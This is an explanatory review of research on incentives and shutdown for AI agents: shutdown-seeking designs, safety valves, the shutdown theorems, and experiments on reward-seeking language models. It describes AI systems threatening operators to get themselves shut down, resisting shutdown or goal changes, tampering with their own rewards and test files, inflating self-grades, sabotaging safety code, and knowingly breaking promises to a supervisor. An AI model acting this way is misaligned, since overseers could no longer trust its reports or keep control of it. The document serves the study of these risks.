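Developers could pay AIs money without finding out what each one wants, since money is useful for almost any goal. But an AI that valued every extra unit of resources equally, and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100.

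The ideal it recommends is a utility function of the form

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of expected future payments, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it avoids risk. Utility can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an even chance of vast wealth or nothing is worth about 0.5. If the AI gives a probability of 0.51 to humans' keeping a promise to pay $x$ dollars, cooperation is better when

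$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5,$$

which Forethought works out as a payment of about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. With trust of 0.8 and the same 50% chance of takeover, the payment falls to about $98. If the AI considers a takeover at least as likely to succeed as the promise is to be kept, no payment is enough.

This AI closely resembles the signal minimiser, because maximising $1 - e^{-\alpha w}$ is the same as minimising $e^{-\alpha w}$, which is 1 when the AI has nothing and approaches a floor of 0 as the AI gets richer. A payment of $394 lowers this quantity to about 0.02, so conquering the universe could lower it only by the remaining 0.02. The office dial is built with such a floor, whereas developers would have to train an AI to treat money this way.

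Forethought argues that developers needn't set an AI's risk aversion exactly. If $\alpha$ were 10,000 times smaller, the required payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a good price for a day of superintelligent work. Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem. Choosing between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of receiving $394, an AI with $\alpha = 0.01$ would cooperate, but a much more risk-averse one would try to steal the $10. As with Redwood Research's proposal, an AI that was nearly certain of success would rebel whatever the offer. Forethought hopes to make deals with less powerful AIs first, and to pay them to reveal any misalignment and help align their successors.

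### When operators may break their word

These schemes combine a promised payment with a threatened penalty, and operators may fail to deliver either. Suppose the agent gets a dial reading of 1 for quiet conduct, 10 for a failed attempt to seize the dial and 0 for a successful one. If the operators always keep their word, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 90%. If they keep the promise of a 1 only 80% of the time and otherwise leave the dial at 10, quiet conduct gets an average reading of 2.8 and the threshold falls to 72%. If they always keep the promise but punish only 80% of failed attempts, leaving the dial at 1 after the rest, the threshold falls only to about 88%. Breaking the promise has the larger effect because the agent risks it whenever it stays quiet, whereas the penalty matters only when an attempt fails.

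The dial's default value determines whether operators must act to deliver the payment or to impose the penalty. If the dial reads 10 until a person turns it down, every absence breaks the operators' promise of payment and gives the agent a reason to look for someone more dependable to provide it. If the dial reads 0 until a person turns it up, the agent receives the payment even when nobody is there. But somebody must then be present to impose the penalty, which gives the agent its old reason to remove that person.

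Operators also have more reason to keep a promise of a low reading than to carry out the full threat. They lose nothing by giving a low reading, and giving it today makes tomorrow's promise more believable. Forethought makes the same argument about small sums of money, which AIs will know people can easily afford. But once the operators have committed to a reading of 10 for the rest of the day, they can't threaten a worse reading or offer a better one, so the agent has no reason to behave until the next morning. They might prefer to forgive part of the penalty in return for good conduct, and an agent that expected this would have less to fear from a failed attempt.

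## Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Operators can also reward an agent by switching it off. Suppose the office dial reads 1 for every hour the agent runs, whatever it does, and counts as 0 when the agent is off. The total is then the number of hours until shutdown. An agent that minimises this total is a shutdown-seeking agent. If its operators promise to switch it off once a backlog of letters is clear, it has a reason to answer the letters quickly.

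An agent whose goal is to be shut down is close to the agent in Martin, Everitt and Hutter's theorem. That agent receives strictly negative rewards and takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The operators get it to do work by controlling when that action becomes available.

### Shutdown as payment

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Most proposals about goals try to make an AI's aims match people's, whereas this goal is useless to people but easy to reach. Barriers keep the AI from reaching it, and the operators lift them when the AI has completed a task.

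The barriers should also be easy to get past for an AI with any capability that would worry the operators. If they fear that the AI will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that anyone can open by cracking its code. The AI then has to earn access by working unless it can hack, in which case it will break into the safe. If they fear that it will get onto the internet, they can keep the shutdown procedure on a website.

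Goldstein and Robinson claim that giving an AI the goal of being shut down has three benefits. The goal is easier to specify than something like human flourishing, since developers can define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold. Developers could train the AI by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button, and the same goal would serve for any task. Training could still go wrong if, for example, the AI came to care about pressing the button and disconnected it so that it could keep pressing. A commenter on their online draft also doubted that the training would carry over to other environments, because a general-purpose AI might learn to look for the button only in the training environment, where pressing it earns a reward.

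The second benefit is that an agent can't keep guarding its success after it has shut down, whereas an agent that has rigged its dial to read 0 can always do more to protect that reading. An agent whose goal is to be shut down would have to do any guarding beforehand. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because it must still be running to believe anything.

The third benefit is that the goal works as a tripwire. An AI that develops a dangerous capability uses it to switch itself off, which stops the AI and alerts the operators. This only works if the AI really has the goal, and Goldstein and Robinson accept that the tripwire wouldn't catch an AI that had learned some other goal and behaved well until its release. They also expect a shutdown-seeking AI to resist having its goal changed, since the change would make shutdown less likely.

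### When a threat is faster than the task

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already given the main reason not to build such an agent, which is that it might do deliberate harm so that people would switch it off. They study an agent that values its normal work until someone presses a shutdown button and values shutting down after that. Let $v$ be the value of normal work and $c$ the value of shutting down after a press. Some harmful action lowers the value of the work by $\chi$ and raises the probability of a press from $q$ to $q+\delta$. Their Theorem 2 says that the agent prefers the harmful action if $c$ is high enough. In their model, the threshold works out as

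$$c > v + \frac{(1-q-\delta)\,\chi}{\delta}.$$

Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent, and doing harm reduces that value by 2 but raises the chance of a press from zero to one half. The agent then does harm when $c$ is above 12. An agent whose only goal is shutdown places no value on the work, so it does harm for any positive $c$.

In the office, suppose clearing the backlog takes 100 hours and making a threat takes 2. If the threat works, the agent's total is 2. If the operators ignore it, the agent goes back to the letters and finishes with a total of 102. The threat therefore pays when

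$$2 + 100(1-p) < 100,$$

which means that it needs only a 2% chance of working. The real chance is probably much higher, because people who find a machine threatening them will usually want to switch it off.

A commenter on the draft compared a shutdown-seeking AI that makes threats with an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless it gets $100 towards a staple factory. The second AI takes a risk, since people may respond by shutting it down, and then it can't make staples. The shutdown-seeking AI takes no such risk, because shutting it down is both how people would defend themselves and what it wants. The commenter also saw no good reason for this AI to stop at threats. It might do some of the harm straight away, as long as it could do more if people left it running.

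Another reader replied that operators should commit to switching the AI off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. This would remove most of the AI's reason to carry threats out, and the operators could learn from each failure. But it would also make threats the quickest way for the AI to get shut down, so it would make them instead of doing tasks such as answering letters.

In their published reply, Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown lets operators fail safely and try again. They imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures to get itself turned off. The operators turn it off, change its surroundings so that disturbing pictures no longer help it reach its goal, and start a new version. One such change is a "slow shutdown", in which operators cut the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the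 shutdown.

Slow shutdown makes threats much less attractive to the agent. Suppose the operators respond to a threat by holding the agent at this low level for 500 hours, which it counts as running time, unless they panic and switch it off at once. If they panic with probability $p$, the threat has an expected total of $502 - 500p$ hours, which beats the 100 hours of honest work only if $p$ is above about 80%. The operators couldn't safely impose the same penalty by leaving the agent at full power, because it could then carry out its threat.

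Slowing the agent stops a threat as effectively as switching it off, unless the agent has already arranged some harm that only it can call off. For instance, it might have scheduled an email sending every client's file to a newspaper at noon. The operators would then have to bargain with it, and immediate shutdown would be easy to offer. So the reply works for disturbing pictures, where the first failure does little damage and the operators can learn from it, but it is much weaker where the first threat could be a disaster. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible. That seems to misplace the burden of proof, because operators need evidence that their particular environment works before they put a dangerous agent in it.

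The draft suggests another penalty, in which the AI has a "happy" shutdown to seek and a "sad" one to avoid. The operators could then punish a threat without leaving the AI running. But an AI that expected a sad shutdown would have a reason to resist it, which is the problem the proposal was meant to remove.

Goldstein and Robinson also consider using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test the process before building AIs with other goals for release. Users would then be safe from AIs that make threats to get themselves shut down, but the released AIs would have no tripwire.

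### Staying off

*Self-shutdown AI*, a forum proposal that received an honourable mention in a contest on AI alignment, proposes making shutdown so easy that an escaped AI would have no reason to do anything else. The AI's prompt tells it to get itself shut down as soon as possible. A program will shut it down in return for the solution to a hard problem in protein design. The prompt also lists people willing to turn the AI off, an internet address that shuts it down on a single request, and a big red button. If the AI escapes and sends the request, the developers fix the hole it escaped through and start again.

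The proposal lists several ways it could fail. The AI might first build a second AI to tell it how to shut down, and the second AI might cause the catastrophe. The original AI might also gather resources first out of general habit, or ignore the prompt. A commenter added that it might try to prevent anyone from activating its successors. The commenter compared it to a "useless box", a toy that switches itself off whenever someone switches it on, and imagined an intelligent version that also destroyed anything that could rebuild it.

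Whether an agent that aims to be shut down has reason to prevent a restart depends on whether its goal includes staying off. Suppose the agent minimises its lifetime running hours and there is a 5% chance that the operators will restart it for another 1,000 hours. That chance adds 50 hours to its expected total, so it would run for up to 50 extra hours now to rule out a restart. Operators who plan to shut down a failed version and try again with a new one are planning such a restart, unless the agent regards the new version as a different agent. If the goal covers only the first shutdown, it gives the agent no reason to prevent a restart or to behave in any particular way after one.

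Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people first would give them a chance to stop the AI, so simply seeking shutdown would be more reliable. They add that people who noticed such a plan could just let the AI shut down. This is persuasive for an AI that can reach its shutdown button now and doesn't care what happens later, but less so for one that wants to stay off permanently, since operators who still have the machine can always break a promise not to restart it. Goldstein and Robinson themselves mention a worse case, in which an AI regards every similar AI as part of itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure they are all off.

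### Safety valves

A shutdown goal could also serve as a backup for an AI that does its work for another reason. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI a primary goal of shutting down quickly and gracefully, and a secondary goal of doing something useful. The AI would do the useful work if it couldn't reach its off switch, but an AI powerful enough to be worrying could reach the switch and would press it. Conitzer compares this to a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

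The design has two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, which is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. Every dangerous capability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the inner sandbox might open if the AI visits a certain website once, or if it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person, so that an AI able to frighten its operators would find the button first.

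This addresses the manipulation objection more directly than slow shutdown does, but only for harm that takes unusual skill. An office agent that sends email as part of its job could leak a confidential letter without using any skill that the puzzles would detect.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the valve to be reliable:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
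- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The assumptions directly imply that nobody ever builds the dangerous AI. The proof is therefore trivial, and Conitzer presents it mainly to show how hard a foolproof version would be.

He doubts several of them. The AI might build other powerful AIs before it shuts down, to check that it has succeeded. It might shut itself down by a destructive method, such as blowing up the world. Adding "gracefully" to the goal helps only if developers can say precisely what it means. A language model trained to complete every objective it receives might also delay the shutdown until it had finished the secondary task.

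Developers could also undermine the scheme. After each shutdown, they might restart the AI with a slightly stronger inner sandbox, until even an AI with worrying capabilities could no longer escape it. Competition would encourage this, because an AI that keeps switching itself off earns nothing. The opposite problem arises if the AI works well for years, and people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it finds the way out and shuts itself down. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves. He is less worried that the AI would waste its time looking for exits, since developers should be able to set things up so that it soon does better by giving up the search and working.

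### Neither seeking nor resisting

An agent that didn't care whether anyone switched it off would have no reason to threaten its operators or disable the off switch. Soares and colleagues examine one way to build such an agent, called utility indifference, which adds a correction so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone uses the switch. Holtman used a related correction in a simulated car factory.

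As a side effect, the method can lead an agent to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal operation is worth 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Because it behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, it also won't accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that machines it builds obey a shutdown command.

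Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, shows that the difficulty is more general. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent in his model can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Under conditions that look innocent, such as planning ahead by predicting its own later choices, he proves three theorems:

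- An agent that prefers the button unpressed tries to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed tries to cause one.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to prevent or cause a press later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss.

The last theorem implies a trade-off between an agent's patience and how easily it can be switched off. Suppose that preventing a press would preserve something worth 100 points ten steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would give up as much as 90 points today to prevent it. At 0.9 it would give up 35, and at 0.5 only 0.1. The agent with a factor of 0.5 is easy to switch off, but it would also do almost no work for a reward ten steps away. A shutdown-seeking agent faces a similar trade-off,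 except that patience makes it put more effort into bringing about its own shutdown rather than preventing it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but shut down on request, either because the request is evidence that something is wrong or because it cares about what people want. Thorstad therefore argues that the theorems don't show that it is hard to build an agent that would stop if asked while heading towards a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the theorems' scope, but it gives little reassurance about signal minimisers, because an agent that cares only about its signal would treat a request to stop only as evidence about that signal.

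### Training agents to be neutral about run length

Thornley avoids the theorems by dropping their assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes. He proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an office agent would prefer a ten-hour day that totals 20 to one that totals 80, but would have no preference between either and a one-hour day that totals 2. It would have no reason to crash its computer after one good hour. The zero point of the dial would also not matter, since moving it changes only how runs of different lengths compare. The agent could still gain by deceiving its operator or rigging the dial within a run of a given length.

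Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, test a training method for this. An agent plays many short runs of the same task, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The reward for collecting a coin worth $c$ in run $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.9 in most of the tests. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one four times in a row. In the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.81 for another long run and about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length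 with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

In the main example, the run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always pressed the button, while agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time. On a measure of randomness with a maximum of 1, the agents trained with the new reward scored 0.99, against 0.20 for the ordinary agents. They collected 90% of the value available in runs of the length they chose, against 94% for the ordinary agents, and learned about as quickly.

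Those percentages leave out a loss that Thorstad considers serious. An agent that always takes the long run gets 3, while one that splits its runs evenly gets about 2.5. If the long run offered a thousand coins, an agent neutral in this way would still take it only half the time. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax" and argues that agents should often prefer longer runs because they can do more good in them.

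The designers need only a rough idea of $m$. When Thornley and colleagues left $m$ out of the formula, the agents' randomness score stayed above 0.5 as long as one coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the other. But an agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time scores 0.5, so the agents could still strongly favour one length.

Thornley and colleagues argue that picking run lengths at random would not lead an agent to resist shutdown at random. In the real world, an agent mostly changes the chances of a longer run, and it usually has to give something up to do so. An agent that made this sacrifice would be like someone who decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin weighted. They expect training to remove such wasteful behaviour, though they describe the fuller argument as somewhat speculative.

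### Tests on larger models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural networks and to grids the agents hadn't seen in training. With two standard algorithms, the new agents collected 11% and 18% more of what was available in runs of their chosen length than ordinary agents did. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suspect the randomness stopped the agents from memorising the training grids.

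The updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also trains two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offers two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad run of each length. Before training, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run was 99.5% and Llama's was 79%. After training, both probabilities were close to 50%, and the models almost never chose a bad run.

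A harder test measures whether the models will give up points to influence their shutdown, a choice they never saw in training. Suppose a short run scores 10, a long run scores 20, and each is equally likely, for an average of 15. The model can make the long run 90% likely by taking 1 point off both scores, which raises the average to 18. A model that maximises its average score should accept this trade, while a neutral one should refuse, because the trade lowers its score whichever run it gets. The results on 500 prompts of this kind were as follows.

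| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models didn't just become more random, since that would have moved Llama's 0.42 up towards 0.5. But Llama seems to have learned a cruder lesson than intended, because it was still reluctant to influence shutdown in control prompts where doing so would have improved its score in both short and long runs. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompt said explicitly that the model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%, which is still too often for operators to rely on it not to interfere with shutdown.

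The models in these tests chose between labelled options and were much weaker than the ones the method is for. The method also has a gap that such tests wouldn't reveal. A defender of the method conceded that neutrality doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create helpers that resist shutdown. If helpers improve the results however long the run lasts, the agent has a reason to make them. The defender replied that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't spend resources to keep its helpers secret, so people would probably notice them.

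## Whether trained models come to pursue the signal

The worries about signal tampering, shutting operators out and threats all assume an agent that aims to keep its signal low. A designer can specify that goal for an idealised planner, but a trained model has whatever goals its training produces.

### The dispute over reward as a goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents do not generally try to get reward. He treats reward as a tool that shapes the agent, whereas many people treat it as a measure of how good an outcome is, which a clever enough agent will pursue. When a cleaning robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as those for recognising rubbish, approaching it and putting it away. The reward goes to the training algorithm, and the robot need not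 represent it.

This account also gives a reason not to expect tampering, which is that training strengthens only what an agent has done. An office agent that has never rigged its dial has no habit of doing so. By the time it is capable enough to try, it may care about the letters and have no reason to want a low reading without them.

Turner's argument shows that training on reward doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show that this outcome is rare. Language models are a harder case for the argument than cleaning robots, because they learn a great deal about graders and unit tests from text before they are trained on reward. The first time a model is given a coding problem in training, it may already reason about what the grader will check. If that reasoning leads to a higher score, training strengthens it like any other, so the mechanism Turner describes can produce a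 model that tries to satisfy its grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this tendency would also be hard to remove. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong goal by adding training tasks on which pursuing that goal scores badly. But a model that aims at the grader's approval, and predicts it correctly, scores well on every added task. Where the grader makes mistakes, such a model scores better than one that does what its developers intended, so training reinforces its pursuit of approval.

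### A goal that fits every task

Reward-seeking is also a simple goal. "Score well" fits every training task, while "write correct code" fits only some of them. A model with this goal can pursue a high score without further reasoning, whereas a model whose secret goal was to have power after its release would first have to work out that scoring well now serves that goal.

Other goals share these advantages. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should think the same of a wider family of "fitness-seekers", and that their risks differ. The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, while another fitness-seeker might want its developers to keep using it. The two would behave differently in an office that replaced any agent whose readings looked suspiciously low.

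The rule "do what the developers want" is as short as a rule to seek reward, and it fits every task that the grader scores correctly. Simplicity therefore favours both rules equally over a large collection of separate habits. The grader's mistakes then favour reward-seeking over obedience.

Varied training makes task-specific habits less competitive with a general habit of working out what the grader wants. Suppose each success strengthens both the general habit and the habit specific to that kind of task by 10%, and the general habit starts out a thousandth as strong as each specific one. After 100 successes on one kind of task, the general habit is still a thousandth as strong as the specific one, because both have grown equally. If the 100 successes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each specific habit grows by a factor of 2.6 and the general one by a factor of almost 14,000, which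 makes the general habit about five times as strong as any of the others.

*Physics of RL* uses its own toy model to examine when training favours reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking that starts out less likely still wins if training is varied enough. The boundary between the conditions where it wins and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each time the starting probability falls by a given factor, the variety has to rise by a roughly fixed factor to compensate.

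Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the amount of computing held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Obedience also works across many environments, so how often graders reward the wrong thing may matter as much as how varied the tasks are.

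### Models that changed their own scores

The early experiments gave models an opportunity to tamper and counted how often they took it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model a task it hadn't trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in 7 of those 45 it also edited the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training on milder forms of gaming had therefore carried over to reward tampering, though rarely.

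*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In each of 500 rounds, a model did a task. In the first condition, it then graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was its reward, so it controlled the reward directly. In the second, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In the third, it gave no grade.

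When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality stayed near 0.05. Without self-grading, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average quality most where quality was hardest to judge, by 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for deciding whether a film review was positive. Part of the excess was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grades didn't affect the reward. Control over the reward accounts for the other 0.37 or so. Inflating grades didn't always displace the task, since Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right.

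The paper also proves that tampering is the best policy under three conditions. Tampering must always bring the maximum reward of 1, it must always be available, and honest work must bring at most some $r$ below 1. An honest step then earns at least $1-r$ less than tampering. The agent can't make up that loss later, because the tampering policy receives the maximum at every later step. For an office agent that could write down its own reading, each hour of good work at a reading of 2 would be 2 points worse than writing a 0.

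The experiment is weaker evidence about what the models were pursuing. Training directly reinforced writing high grades, so even a model with no concept of reward would have learned to write them, as Turner's account predicts.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

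One remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Cheating earned the same rewards with or without this instruction, so the rewards alone can't explain what the model learned. How the model interpreted the cheating must have mattered too. This fits Turner's view better than the idea that training on reward simply instils a desire for reward. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation prompting can still leave undesirable behaviour.

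### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues use "grader" to mean any automated process that scores a model's outputs in training or in a test, or monitors them in use. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that wants to follow the developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues tell the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on such beliefs.

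The obvious way to test for reward-seeking is to mention the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a case in which a user asked for a random odd number, while an apparently stray block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But models often recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did so and wrote the code the user preferred. A reward-seeker might do the same if it believed the real graders were checking for loyalty to the user.

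The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. The documents included news articles, company memos and textbooks, all written as though some claim were true. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (words and fragments of words). The documents described what somebody preferred but never how an AI system responded, so that the model couldn't simply copy a response.

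The first claims concerned three harmless choices in the programming language Python:

- building a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a step-by-step loop
- putting text in single or double quotation marks
- catching errors or letting the program fail

Teaching a model one preference at a time gave misleading results. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European Union law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, so it used them. A model that starts using comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them might likewise have inferred that users want them.

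The solution was to teach opposing preferences in pairs. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. Let $p$ be the share of answers that contain a feature when the grader prefers it and a rival authority prefers its opposite, and let $q$ be the share when the two preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

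A positive result means the model's answers favour the grader. The measure uses odds, so it stays useful when a feature appears in almost all answers or almost none. The grader's rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The law served as a control because models had little reason to follow it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to training that moved the model towards users but was too weak to overcome its original preference for the grader. That is plausible, but the method's one failure still overstated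 reward-seeking.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four copies of o3 that OpenAI saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each copy, the researchers trained 36 models, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the resulting 144 models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

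Averaged over those tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whichever authority opposed it. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on ordinary agentic coding and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

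Some innocent explanations would also fit the stable preferences between the other authorities. For example, later copies might simply remember the documents better. That would make a slight existing preference for the grader more visible, while a model with no preference between users and the leadership would still show no gap between them. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

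They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The new documents described tasks that an agent could complete only by secretly breaking a rule. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded completing the task by any means and that the leadership insisted on honesty, while another learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

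| What the model had learned | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

Changing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early copy and about 68 for the late one. The late copy sometimes stated its choice in its written reasoning. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, changing the beliefs again had a small effect on the early copy and a large one on the late copy.

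The late copy's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did little to change its honesty. The large change was in the other condition, where a model that usually broke its promise began to keep it once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is encouraging for anyone with a reliable grader, but it also means the model's honesty could disappear if its beliefs about the grader changed.

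A further test used two models that Redwood Research had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues measured the models' preference for the grader when choosing between comprehensions and loops. The average gap had grown from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster. The documents never mentioned unit-test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

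### Limits and a failed replication

A reward-seeker may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval now so that nobody modifies it before it can pursue some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish the two, because both kinds of model respond to beliefs about what the grader rewards. The difference matters to operators because offering a good score as an incentive might satisfy the first kind of model, but the second would take the score and keep its other goal. A natural next test would change a model's beliefs about what the grader can do to it, while leaving its beliefs about the grader's preferences alone.

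The measure also compares only the authorities that the researchers chose. For example, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour might influence o3 more than either the grader or the leadership does. Documents about one authority may have been more believable than documents about another, which would distort the ranking, though it couldn't explain a change between two copies trained on the same documents. The extra training might also have changed the models in ways unrelated to the intended beliefs. Most of the tasks were short, and all the evidence about change during training comes from one run of one model family.

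vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, attempted a replication as a course project. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. This is evidence against the idea that any such training makes a model more reward-seeking, but it is hard to say how strong it is. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the beliefs didn't take hold. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect.

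### Warnings and penalties

Experiments with negative signals are especially relevant because a dissatisfaction dial is itself a negative signal. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave language-model agents a one-bit warning whenever they did something dangerous in a small grid world. The agents also saw an ordinary reward, but not the hidden score that measured safe performance. After every three attempts, the model reviewed what had happened and rewrote a list of rules for its next attempts. Its weights never changed, so anything it learned had to be in the list.

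With three rounds of three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a median of zero warnings in all five environments. In one environment, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where the agent could never retrieve it. The agent concluded that certain squares were dangerous to enter from the north and took a detour. The detour lowered its visible reward from 45 to 43 but raised its hidden score from 35 to 43. An agent that reviewed only its rewards kept taking the shortest route.

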